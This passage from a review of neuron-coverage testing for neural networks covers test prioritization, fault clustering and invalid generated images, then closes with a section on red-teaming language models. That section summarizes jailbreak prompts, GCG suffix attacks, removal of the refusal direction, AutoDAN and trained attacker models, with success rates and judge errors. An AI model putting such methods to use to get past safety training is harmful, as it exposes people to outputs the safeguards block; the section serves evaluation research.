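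The choice of measure made less difference when selecting images for retraining. Feng and colleagues retrained eight networks on the first 10% of the adversarial examples in each ordering and reported an average accuracy of 96% for DeepGini and 83% to 85% for the coverage methods, but they did not include a random selection for comparison. Weiss and Tonella included one, and DeepGini beat it by at most 1.3 percentage points on their more realistic mixture of images. KMNC, which they ran with only two sections per neuron to save time, did almost 2 points worse than random on the mixed MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images.

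### Newer networks

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (September 2026), Haoran Li, Jialuo Chen and colleagues propose an ordering called DuFP and test it against 22 others. They use six datasets, two of them text, each in natural, corrupted and adversarial versions. The models include DeiT, a vision transformer, which they test on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows APFD in percent for two of the image datasets.

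| Ordering | ImageNet-100, natural | ImageNet-100, corrupted | ImageNet-100, adversarial | SVHN, natural | SVHN, corrupted | SVHN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, total | 67.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| NC, additional | 49.7 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepGini | 86.9 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 |
| DuFP | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |

Sorting by total neuron coverage was clearly better than random on both networks, and was the best method on the adversarial SVHN images. Haoran Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes happen to activate rare internal states. But the same ordering did almost as well on natural SVHN images, so its success did not depend on the attacks. DeepGini changed more, falling to the level of chance on the adversarial images. Some attacks keep altering an image after the network has changed its answer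 and can leave the network very confident in the wrong one, which would make uncertainty a poor guide to faults.

The additional method, which chooses images to increase the coverage of the whole selection, had APFD scores between 49.3% and 50.9% in all 18 settings. Such scores would be expected if coverage stops rising after a few images and the rest follow in random order. They show that neuron coverage cannot order a large pool, but the first few dozen images could still contain more errors than a random sample. APFD averages over the whole ordering, so a difference in so few images would hardly change it.

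KMNC keeps rising for much longer, so it tests the additional method better. Its APFD was 41.0% on natural Fashion-MNIST images and 39.7% on natural CIFAR-10 images, so images chosen to fill new sections were less likely to be misclassified. This agrees with the negative correlations that Ming Yan and colleagues found for suites of equal size. On news articles, however, its APFD was 76.9%, so the direction again depended on the task.

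*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* likewise concludes that coverage is less effective than uncertainty or surprise for choosing tests. Activations can still be informative. DuFP, which ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings, works entirely from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. To judge whether a prediction has support in the training data, it measures how close the image is to the training images of the predicted class and of the strongest competing class. Coverage instead uses activations to measure how much of the network a test suite has exercised.

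Prioritization also has a narrower purpose than coverage. DeepGini and DuFP rank the images that a tester already has, and neither can show that an important kind of image is missing. APFD counts every misclassified image as a separate fault, so an ordering that begins with a hundred near-identical mistakes scores as well as one that begins with a hundred different ones.

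## Does the result depend on what counts as a fault?

Most of the studies judged coverage by counting wrong outputs, often on adversarial examples. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists 36 papers on test generation that report how many error-revealing inputs they produced, but only nine that measure how varied the errors were. Such a count may include the same fault many times, mistakes that would rarely occur in ordinary use, and failures on images that nobody could label. Studies that used other measures still found that most coverage criteria predict faults poorly, but the strongly negative correlations did not reappear.

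### Many errors can share one cause

Suppose two test suites each contain 1,000 handwritten digits. Suite A produces 90 errors, all because the network misreads 7s with a crossbar. Suite B produces 10 errors, each with a different cause. If each cause counts as one fault, A reveals one fault and B reveals ten. If B also has higher coverage, the comparison is evidence against coverage when a study counts errors, but evidence for it when the study counts faults.

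But B is not necessarily the better suite. If crossed 7s make up 4% of the digits the network will process in use, and B's ten causes together affect only 1%, A has exposed the bigger problem. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) score a set of discovered errors by how well it represents a sample of the inputs expected in use. Each further error of the same kind adds less to the score, so the 90 errors in suite A would together score far less than 90 times as much as the first alone.

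Counting faults requires a way to tell them apart, and a network's faults can't be traced to a line of code. A simple method is to treat each pair of true and predicted labels as one type of fault, which allows at most 90 types for ten classes. Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a finer method in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. They collect every training and test image that a network misclassifies and pass it through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, to get 512 numbers that describe the image's content. They add the true and predicted labels, then use UMAP to reduce the data to fewer numbers while keeping similar images close together. HDBSCAN then groups the images into dense clusters, each counted as one fault, and discards isolated images as noise.

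They applied this to six network-dataset pairs and found between 85 and 187 clusters in each. To check that a cluster represents a single fault, they took the ten largest clusters from each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining images.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
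|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet-20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The original networks misclassified all these images, and a retrained network will not make exactly the same mistakes, so some of the improvement on other clusters may just be random variation in training. The much larger improvement within a cluster shows that its images have something in common. But they may share only their labels, because training on more cats that the network mistook for dogs would probably help with other such cats, whatever caused the mistakes. A comparison with random groups of errors that share the same true and predicted labels would have tested this.

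*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses a more direct check. It deliberately introduces causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera, so it is known in advance which failures share a cause.

### Coverage and the number of distinct faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and counted the fault clusters that each suite reached. They compared this number with seven coverage criteria and with geometric diversity, a measure that does not use the network under test. If V is a matrix with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in suite S, its geometric diversity is

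G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span, so it is larger when the images differ more. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first image's, the determinant falls to 0.36.

Geometric diversity correlated significantly and positively with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network and suite size. The coverage criteria did so in only 18 of 210 cases. Of these criteria, KMNC did best, with 5 of 30, and distance-based surprise coverage had none.

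These totals exaggerate the difference. With 60 suites, a correlation needs to be about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so 0.26 counts as a success and 0.24 as a failure. The table gives Spearman's rho for four of the networks, averaged over the five suite sizes.

| Network | NC | KMNC | TKNC | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network (CIFAR-10) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
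| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| LeNet-4 (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Geometric diversity was consistently better, but its correlations were weak too, and on Fashion-MNIST it was only slightly ahead of KMNC. Of the 210 results for coverage, 18 were significant and positive. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage may have a slight positive relation to the number of faults.

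The comparison also favors geometric diversity because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the fault clusters. A suite that is more spread out in those features will tend to reach more clusters. The group checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, whether classified correctly or not, and found that suites reaching more of these clusters did not contain more faults. This is somewhat reassuring, but defining the faults with different features would have been a fairer test.

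In small suites, counting clusters is almost the same as counting errors. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 12 of every 100 images here. If its 85 clusters were all the same size, those 12 errors would fall into about 11 of them. In a suite of 1,000, about 121 errors would fall into about 65 clusters, so the two counts could differ much more. At that size, four of the structural criteria had correlations between 0.27 and 0.32 on LeNet-5, close to the 0.35 for geometric diversity. This is the most favorable result for coverage in the study, but it may be peculiar to LeNet-5, since the four criteria had lower correlations on the other three networks in the table.

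This LeNet-5 was also unusually inaccurate. It classified 87.85% of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.68% for the one that Junjie Chen and colleagues tested. A weaker network makes more errors that can be clustered, but they may not resemble the errors of a network that someone would use in practice.

Coverage is therefore still a poor predictor when distinct faults are counted, but the strongly negative correlations disappear. Ming Yan and colleagues found correlations of -0.85 to -0.97 between KMNC and the error share on LeNet-5, while the average correlation in this study is 0.04. We cannot attribute the change to counting distinct faults alone, because this study also used natural images instead of adversarial ones.

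It also leaves open Pei and colleagues' claim that the coverage term in *DeepXplore* yields fewer but more varied errors. Testing this claim would require clustering the errors that the same generator produces with and without the term. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* gives some reason to doubt the claim, since it describes evidence that existing generators produce many redundant errors from a limited set of alterations.

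Another definition of a fault is a systematic confusion between two classes. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) calculated five coverage criteria separately for each class in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Many classes had similar scores, and 40 had an NBC of zero, so the paper concludes that the criteria cannot distinguish between classes. However, two classes can have the same score while activating different neurons. The paper's tool, DeepInspect, compares the activation patterns of two classes directly and predicts confusion when the patterns are similar. The activations therefore contained information about this kind of fault that was lost in the coverage scores.

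### Errors on natural images

An adversarial attack searches for an error near a chosen picture, but errors in ordinary use depend on which pictures the classifier receives, so findings about adversarial examples may not hold for ordinary errors. This objection applies to results that favor neuron coverage as well as to those that don't. Ma and colleagues, for instance, supported their coverage criteria by showing that adversarial examples raise coverage.

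Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, tested 11 structural criteria on natural inputs, using six image datasets and nine networks. They examined whether coverage reflects how diverse a test suite is, whether it helps find errors among familiar kinds of images, and whether it can detect images from outside the training distribution.

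Criteria that consider how neurons relate to one another correlated more strongly with diversity than criteria that treat each neuron separately. The correlation was high for two criteria based on paths through the network, of the kind *NPC* proposes. This supports the argument that counting neurons one at a time misses how they act together. It does not show that paths predict errors, because a diverse test suite can consist entirely of images the network classifies correctly.

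The results for finding errors were mixed. Zhiyu Wang and colleagues report that SNAC, NBC and the two surprise measures can all help put natural errors first. All four compare test inputs with the training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* summarizes the same study as showing that surprise detects errors better than criteria based on neuron outputs.

The result for SNAC is hard to reconcile with Weiss and Tonella's experiments, where sorting ordinary images by SNAC was barely better than random. Different settings may explain this, since Zhiyu Wang and colleagues found that settings strongly affect results, especially those that determine how finely a criterion divides activations. If so, a tester would need to find good settings for each new network, which probably requires labeled errors.

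SNAC and NBC also worked well for detecting images from outside the training distribution, and they took less computation than surprise. But an unfamiliar image does not necessarily reveal a fault. For example, a digit classifier can only give a wrong label to a picture of a shoe.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* also describes a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that doesn't use labels. They altered inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output, and measured how often the network's output differed from what was expected. Some coverage criteria correlated with this rate, but the correlations varied with test suite size, type of alteration and dataset.

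The doubts about neuron coverage, KMNC and similar criteria therefore also apply to natural images. SNAC and NBC are a partial exception, though the evidence that they find natural errors is inconsistent.

### Images that nobody could label

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. For an animal classifier, a digitally altered image of a dog can be valid even if it looks unrealistic, while a realistic image of a car is invalid. Validity therefore differs from naturalness, which Harel-Canada and colleagues measured with the Inception Score and FID.

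Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, estimated how many generated images are invalid. They tested *DeepXplore* and two other generators that use neuron coverage: DLFuzz, which adds noise to images, and DeepConcolic, which solves for images that activate chosen neurons. The generators produced tests for four MNIST networks and four SVHN networks.

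Dola and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on each dataset to judge validity automatically. A VAE learns to compress and reconstruct images, and it assigns a low probability to images unlike its training data. They set the probability cutoff for valid images where it best separated ordinary test images from those in another dataset, which was pictures of clothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN.

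On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid. On MNIST, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images were invalid when it covered part of the image with a small patch, but less than 1% were invalid when it altered random squares. All of DeepConcolic's images were invalid.

The estimate also depended heavily on the validator. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the MNIST networks and fewer than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, another model that estimates how probable an image is, rejected every image for all four. There is strong evidence that these programs produce many invalid tests, but 42% is not a reliable estimate of the proportion.

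Dola and colleagues also report that invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of their comparisons. A third of those comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid images. Without DeepConcolic, the share falls to about 60%, and this figure still doesn't separate the effect of validity from the effect of the number of images. For example, on one MNIST network, DLFuzz's valid images reached a KMNC of 47.5% and its invalid ones only 1.6%, but fewer than 1% of its images were invalid.

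A smaller comparison on LeNet-1 avoids this problem by using the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images from each generator.

| Generator | Neurons covered by 100 valid images | By 100 invalid images | By both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepXplore* | 36 of 52 | 35 of 52 | 42 of 52 |
| DLFuzz | 24 of 52 | 23 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

Invalid images covered almost as many neurons here as valid ones. With *DeepXplore*, adding them raised the suite's coverage from 69% to 81%, so a tester could not tell from the score whether the suite had improved or had just gained unusable images. This does not prove that invalid images are especially good at increasing coverage, because a hundred more valid images might have raised it too.

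Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to the quantity that *DeepXplore* maximizes. Over 200 starting images, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many for the SVHN networks. The valid tests covered at least as many neurons as those from the original program. This is evidence against the stronger claim that higher coverage necessarily makes tests less natural. But Dola and colleagues used the same VAE to guide the search and to check the results, so some of the valid images might not look realistic to a person.

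### What people thought of the images

Riccio and Tonella used 220 crowdsourced assessors and two automatic validators to judge images from five generators on three classification tasks. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images, compared with 58% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different sets of generators. Riccio and Tonella did not include DeepConcolic, and three of their five generators do not edit pixels directly. Two of these alter a compact representation learned by a generative model, and the third edits the curves that make up a handwritten digit.

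The automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They did poorly on complex images, and on simple images that people could recognize but that looked unlike the original dataset. The second weakness is serious if testing is meant to find gaps in the training data. A validator trained on ships at sea, for example, could reject Goldman and Tsotsos's ship in a dry dock.

Even a valid image may have the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella found that a small change to an image can change its correct label, although people who use generators usually assume that it does not. If a generator closes the gaps in a 3 so that people read it as an 8, a network that answers 8 is correct, but a study that keeps the original label will count the answer as an error.

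Removing invalid and mislabeled images would reduce the large error counts that coverage-guided programs report, so it gives no reason to expect a stronger relation between coverage and faults. Its effect on comparisons between generators is harder to predict. A gradient attack that makes very small changes may lose fewer images than a program that rotates or covers images, but confirming this for a particular experiment requires checking the images.

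### Coverage as a check for untested regions

Some researchers would object to judging coverage by any of these measures. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised programmers to use coverage to find code that no test has run, not to predict how many bugs a test suite will reveal. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* also distinguishes coverage from the ability to reveal faults.

This is a reasonable defense of coverage, but the early papers also claimed that coverage improves fault detection, and the correlation studies tested that claim fairly. Those studies are much weaker evidence against using coverage to look for gaps, because a test suite can expose few errors and still have no important gaps.

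A coverage score useful for finding gaps should fall when a suite lacks an important kind of input. Ming Yan and colleagues found that neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in suites of the same size, which suggests that it can help reveal when whole classes are missing. Zhiyu Wang and colleagues' results for path criteria are also encouraging.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found much less agreement between coverage and variety. Coverage and geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 combinations. But they drew their suites at random from all ten classes, so the suites probably differed little in variety. Coverage may be able to show that a suite is missing a whole class, such as trucks, but not that it has little variety within a class, such as when all the trucks are red.

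Invalid images are a problem for this use too. Dola and colleagues point out that an ordinary program usually checks its inputs in separate code, so an invalid input covers little of the main code. A network has no such separation, so an unrecognizable picture can activate the same neurons as a valid one. They suggest placing a detector for unfamiliar inputs in front of the network and testing the network only on inputs the detector accepts. This would stop invalid images from hiding gaps, but would also exclude any unusual photographs that the detector wrongly rejected.

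A gap in neuron coverage is also harder to act on than a gap in code coverage. A programmer can read an untested line of code and work out which input would reach it, but a tester can't do the same with an inactive neuron, and perhaps no valid image would activate it. Shenao Yan and colleagues also showed, using gradient attacks, that covering a neuron does not rule out errors there.

Testers can therefore treat low coverage as a reason to look for missing inputs, but high coverage doesn't show that they can stop testing. None of these studies tested this use directly, which would mean removing one kind of picture from a suite, such as night scenes, and seeing whether testers could identify the gap from the coverage report.

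## Which problems would recur in red-teaming a language model?

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it behave badly. An image classifier returns a single label that a tester can compare with the correct one, but a request to a language model can have many acceptable answers and many harmful ones. A judge therefore has to decide whether each answer is bad. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 39 used a trained classifier as judge, 35 used another language model, 14 searched the answer for refusal phrases, and only 13 used people. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

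Most of the problems from the image studies recur in some form. Unequal test sizes and unreliable verdicts become more serious, while direct optimization seems to be a weaker alternative to coverage for text than for images. Several groups have tested neuron-level coverage on language models since 2024, but mostly to see whether it separates known attack prompts from other text, not whether it helps find new failures.

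### Separating known attacks from other prompts

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary requests and replaced 500 of them with an equal number of other prompts. Some replacements were plainly harmful requests, which safety-trained models usually refuse. Others were attack prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a refusal. The table shows how much each replacement changed neuron coverage, relative to its original value.

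| Model | Attention layers, harmful requests | Attention layers, attack prompts | MLP layers, harmful requests | MLP layers, attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | -0.17% | 4.99% | -4.29% | -1.94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.99% | 14.46% | 1.04% | 1.07% |
| Pythia-12B | -1.07% | 18.03% | -1.74% | -1.59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | -3.14% | 5.18% | 0.04% | 0.50% |

In every model, attack prompts raised coverage in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Coverage barely changed or fell slightly in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The result is clearer than most results for image classifiers, but it depends on which layers the tester counts.

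In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started instead with a suite of harmful requests from two collections, SorryBench and ORBench. They proposed new criteria based on learned directions in a model's activations, but also calculated five neuron-level criteria for comparison, including NC, TKNC and NLC. They added the same number of prompts of different kinds to the suite and averaged the percentage change in coverage over the five criteria and three chat models.

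| Prompts added | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from the same collection | +8.75% | +7.90% |
| Successful attacks from the same collection | +9.60% | +12.89% |
| Paraphrases of harmful requests | +7.77% | +21.65% |
| Harmless requests | +21.56% | +43.26% |

In a suite of harmful requests, harmless requests raised the scores far more than successful attacks did. Attack prompts had raised them more in the earlier result, where the rest of the suite was ordinary requests. Coverage seems to rise with any text that differs from the rest of the suite, harmful or not.

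The first two rows of the table are the most useful for red-teaming, because the prompts come from the same source and differ mainly in whether they succeeded. The difference is under one percentage point on SorryBench and five on ORBench. When Wei and colleagues replaced prompts with successful attacks instead of adding the attacks, the average rose by only 1.58% and 0.70%. The averages, however, give a lot of weight to criteria that start from very low values, and NC started at 0.99 or higher, so it could hardly rise.

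Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, added a control that the early image experiments lacked. They studied ordinary language tasks, such as sorting news articles, with models that included BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that it misclassified or 5,000 that it still classified correctly. On average, the misclassified versions raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the correctly classified ones. The difference was larger in some settings. For GPT-type models, for example, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 percentage points with the misclassified versions and 1.9 with the others. There may be a real signal, but most of the rise in coverage comes from adding new text of any kind.

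### Prompts, tokens and length

The problem of suite size carries over and gets worse. A suite of images grows only when a tester adds images, but a suite of prompts also grows when the prompts get longer. Suppose a criterion counts a neuron as covered if it passes its threshold at any token, and each neuron does so at one token in 1,000, independently. For m prompts of n tokens each, the expected coverage is

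NC = 1 - 0.999^(m · n)

A hundred prompts of 10 tokens would cover 63% of the neurons, and a hundred of 50 tokens would cover 99%. Wrapping each request in a long template would therefore raise coverage even if the template never worked as an attack.

Including the answers' tokens when measuring coverage would add another bias. A refusal is often a sentence or two, while a harmful answer may run for pages. Successful attacks would then raise coverage just by producing longer answers, and researchers could mistake the resulting correlation for evidence that coverage predicts harmful answers.

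The existing studies avoid the most serious form of this problem. Zhou and colleagues measured activations only at the last token of each prompt, so each prompt gave one value per neuron. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which also gives one value per neuron. Length can still affect this average, because high and low values tend to cancel out in a long text, so a long prompt may cover fewer neurons than a short one.

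Zhou and colleagues also repeated their measurements over the first tokens of the answers. In the three larger models, the difference in coverage between attack prompts and paraphrases of ordinary requests shrank as the models wrote more. They suggest that larger models produce more varied answers, which makes the suites look more alike. But they stopped after about ten tokens, and a model may not have written anything harmful by then. To test coverage over whole answers, researchers would have to match the number of prompts and the number of tokens they count.

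### From known attacks to new failures

Recognizing known attacks may help to filter prompts, but a red-teamer needs prompts that nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues tested whether coverage could help find such prompts in a small trial on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They began with five known attack prompts, and in each of five rounds another model rewrote the current prompts. One version of the search continued from the rewrites that raised coverage most, and the other from rewrites chosen at random. They reported 6, 11, 19, 24 and 32 successful prompts with coverage, compared with 2, 2, 6, 9 and 12 with random selection.

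The difference is large, but some of it may be due to luck. Coverage can affect the search only after the first rewrites exist, so if both versions began with the same five prompts, the 6 to 2 lead in the first round was luck. Later rounds built on that lead. The trial also used only one model and did not include a version that continued from the rewrites that succeeded, which is what most red-teamers would try first.

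Ren and colleagues ran a larger search, generating 10,000 altered texts with each method. They were looking for wrong answers on language tasks, not harmful answers.

| Guidance | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| NC, NBC and SNAC together | 2,045 |

NC added only 15 errors, which could easily be chance. The other gains are bigger, but the design may explain part of them. The guided searches kept altering texts that had already been changed, whereas the unguided method seems to have altered only the originals. Repeated changes take a text further from its original, which makes errors more likely. The combined search accepted a text if any of the three scores rose, so it probably accumulated the most changes. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts but choose them at random.

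### Direct search as a competitor

Gradient attacks, the main alternative to coverage for images, are less effective on text because a tester can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. Wan and colleagues applied GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose text to add to a prompt, to 520 harmful requests. It succeeded on 4.2% of them with Llama-2-7B and 5.0% with Llama-3-8B, according to their human labels. The exact rates may not generalize beyond these two old, small models and this version of the attack, but they are far below the near-certain success of PGD on images.

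Wan and colleagues also tested a stronger direct method, which removes the direction in the model's internal activations that carries refusal. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge and the model. Like neuron coverage, it requires access to the model's internals. However, it changes the model rather than finding a prompt that a user could send, so it is an alternative to coverage only if the aim is to learn what the model could produce.

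*LeCov* (2024) is a rare comparison of coverage-guided search with direct competitors, in this case random search and two versions of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts toward a chosen output. It reports an average test success rate for coverage-guided search of 76 on LLaMA2-7B and 49 on Vicuna, compared with 57 and 43 for the other methods. On one set of factual questions with LLaMA2-7B, the best coverage criterion reached 86, the better version of AutoDAN 70, and random search 60. These results are the opposite of those for images. But AutoDAN is designed to overcome refusals, and at least two of the four datasets consist of factual questions, where the failures are presumably wrong answers.

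A search that pursues both success and variety may do worse at each. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' image experiments, attack success fell as the coverage term gained weight. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a milder trade-off. Rewarding varied attacks slightly lowered success on the goals used in training but raised it on new goals, a gain that wouldn't show up in a simple count of errors. With some settings, training collapsed completely. The reward was for variety in the attacks' text, so the result doesn't show that covering neurons would have the same benefit.

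### Unreadable and unusual text

Optimized text can be gibberish, much as optimized images can be noise. A standard measure of this is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( -(1/n) · Σ log p(token i, given the earlier tokens) )

Zhou and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than plainly worded harmful requests. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and it is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the filter caught 81.5% of GCG's prompts but only 9.4% of those in JailBreakV, the study's main collection of attacks, and none from two other sources. These other attacks use readable templates and instructions, so the problem of unreadable text applies only to some attacks.

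Attack prompts may raise coverage because they are unusual text, even when they are readable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, coverage rose most on Pythia-12B, which has no safety training and so no trained refusal for an attack to overcome. They suggest that unusual templates may be responsible. They also trained a small classifier to recognize attack prompts from the number of active neurons in each part of a model. Its average accuracy was highest, at 95.23%, on OPT-125M, which has no safety training either. Activations can evidently be used to identify the kind of text a model is given, but that is different from detecting a failure of its safety training.

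Naturalness also has a different meaning in red-teaming. A classifier's mistake on an unrecognizable picture is hardly a fault, but a language model that gives dangerous instructions in response to a strange prompt has really failed, because an attacker can send any text. Naturalness matters more for estimating how often ordinary users will get bad answers. For coverage, the main difficulty is separating the effect of a template from the effect of a failure. Researchers could do this by comparing prompts that share a template but differ in whether they make the model fail.

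### Drift toward one kind of attack

Skew carries over, but with language models the clearest evidence of it comes from rewarding success, not coverage. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one language model to attack another. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward r of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training then made each attack more or less likely according to

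A = (r - average r of the 16 attacks) / (standard deviation of r)

The formula has no term for variety, so an attack that repeats an earlier success scores as high as a new one. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request, using numerical summaries of their meaning. After 12 rounds against an unchanging target, this distance had fallen to 49.6% of its original value. When the target model also trained on the attacks, the distance was still at 89.1% after 12 rounds, but training the target only delayed the decline. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled failures, which rewarded repetition. Tava ran each condition only once.

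Coverage might help if it fell when attacks became too similar. Ren and colleagues found some support for this in ordinary language tasks. Texts from two classes usually had higher coverage than an equal number from one class, and the scores followed the expected order in 30 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. For harmful requests, Wei and colleagues found that neuron-level coverage did not rise consistently with variety. They compared suites of 100 prompts that spanned two, five or ten kinds of harm. The average score was 3.93% lower with five kinds than with two, and 1.12% higher with ten than with two.

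One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues trained their models to distinguish the classes, which probably made activations differ quite a lot between classes. A chat model is not trained in a comparable way to sort requests by type of harm. The suites of harmful requests were also much smaller, and NC was again nearly full from the start.

A search for coverage can also skew which inputs are tested, as it did when altered digits turned into 8s. Wei and colleagues selected prompts by neuron-level coverage from a pool in which half were paraphrases or harmless requests, which were of no use for the test. Of the first half selected, only 25% on SorryBench and 38% on ORBench were new harmful requests, compared with the 50% expected from random selection.

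Red-teamers can also encourage variety without using neurons. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods, including curiosity-driven red teaming, which rewards novelty, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches for attacks that are both effective and different. Coverage would have to do better than these methods. Many studies would not detect the problem, since only 11 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed measured the diversity of attacks.

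### Unreliable judges

Most image studies had a fairly reliable oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output was wrong, but red-teaming often lacks one. Wan and colleagues scored the same 1,040 answers with eight automated judges, and the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. With the HarmBench classifier, GCG's success rate was 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3. With OpenAI Moderation, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. Human labels, which came from a single annotator, showed little difference between the models.

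OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Across both models, it flagged 13 of the 48 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones, so only 22% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

Changing the judge can also reverse much larger differences. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

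False alarms are especially damaging when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the formula for the share of reported successes that are real. Let π be the share of attempts that truly succeed, η the chance that the judge flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless answer. Then

share of reported successes that are real = π · η / (π · η + (1 - π) · φ)

By that paper's estimate, judges that match text patterns detect about 90% of successful attacks on modern models (η = 0.9) but also count about 30% of failed attacks as successes (φ = 0.3). If 5% of attacks work, only 14% of the reported successes are real. Lowering φ to 0.01 would raise this share to 83%.

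A judge's mistakes can hide a correlation with coverage. The success rate it reports is φ + π · (η - φ). If φ and η are the same for all suites, any real difference between two suites is multiplied by η - φ. With the values above, a real difference of 5 percentage points becomes 3, on top of a background of about 30% false alarms. A study would need many more prompts to detect it.

A judge's errors can also create a correlation between coverage and measured harm. Suppose two suites both have a true success rate of 5%, but one contains many requests about weapons. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both suites, but wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers in the weapons suite and 2% in the other, the reported success rates are 14% and 6.4%. If the weapons requests also activate more neurons, coverage will appear to predict harm. More prompts would not correct this error, so researchers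 would have to check a sample of answers by hand from both high-coverage and low-coverage suites.

### How rare are the failures?

Almost every picture has an adversarial example close to it, but failures of safety-trained language models may be rarer, at least in response to ordinary requests. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on some attempts and not on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behavior the prompt's elicitation probability. If the average chance is one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the behavior, but a billion requests after release would produce it about 1,000 times. They found that the highest elicitation probability among the prompts they tried grew predictably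 with the number of prompts, which let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the scale of the test.

Coverage could be more useful for a language model if its failures occur only in a few unusual internal states, because a test suite that reaches more states would have a better chance of finding the failures. In image classifiers, by contrast, right and wrong outputs often seemed to share the same states.

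The rarity of failures could also make coverage harder to use and to evaluate. Most newly covered states would contain no failure, so the coverage score would rarely direct testers to one that did. If one prompt in 1,000 fails, 37% of random suites of 1,000 prompts contain no failure, and most others contain only one or two. A correlation between coverage and failures would therefore be hard to detect, as it was with random suites of natural images. A judge's false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

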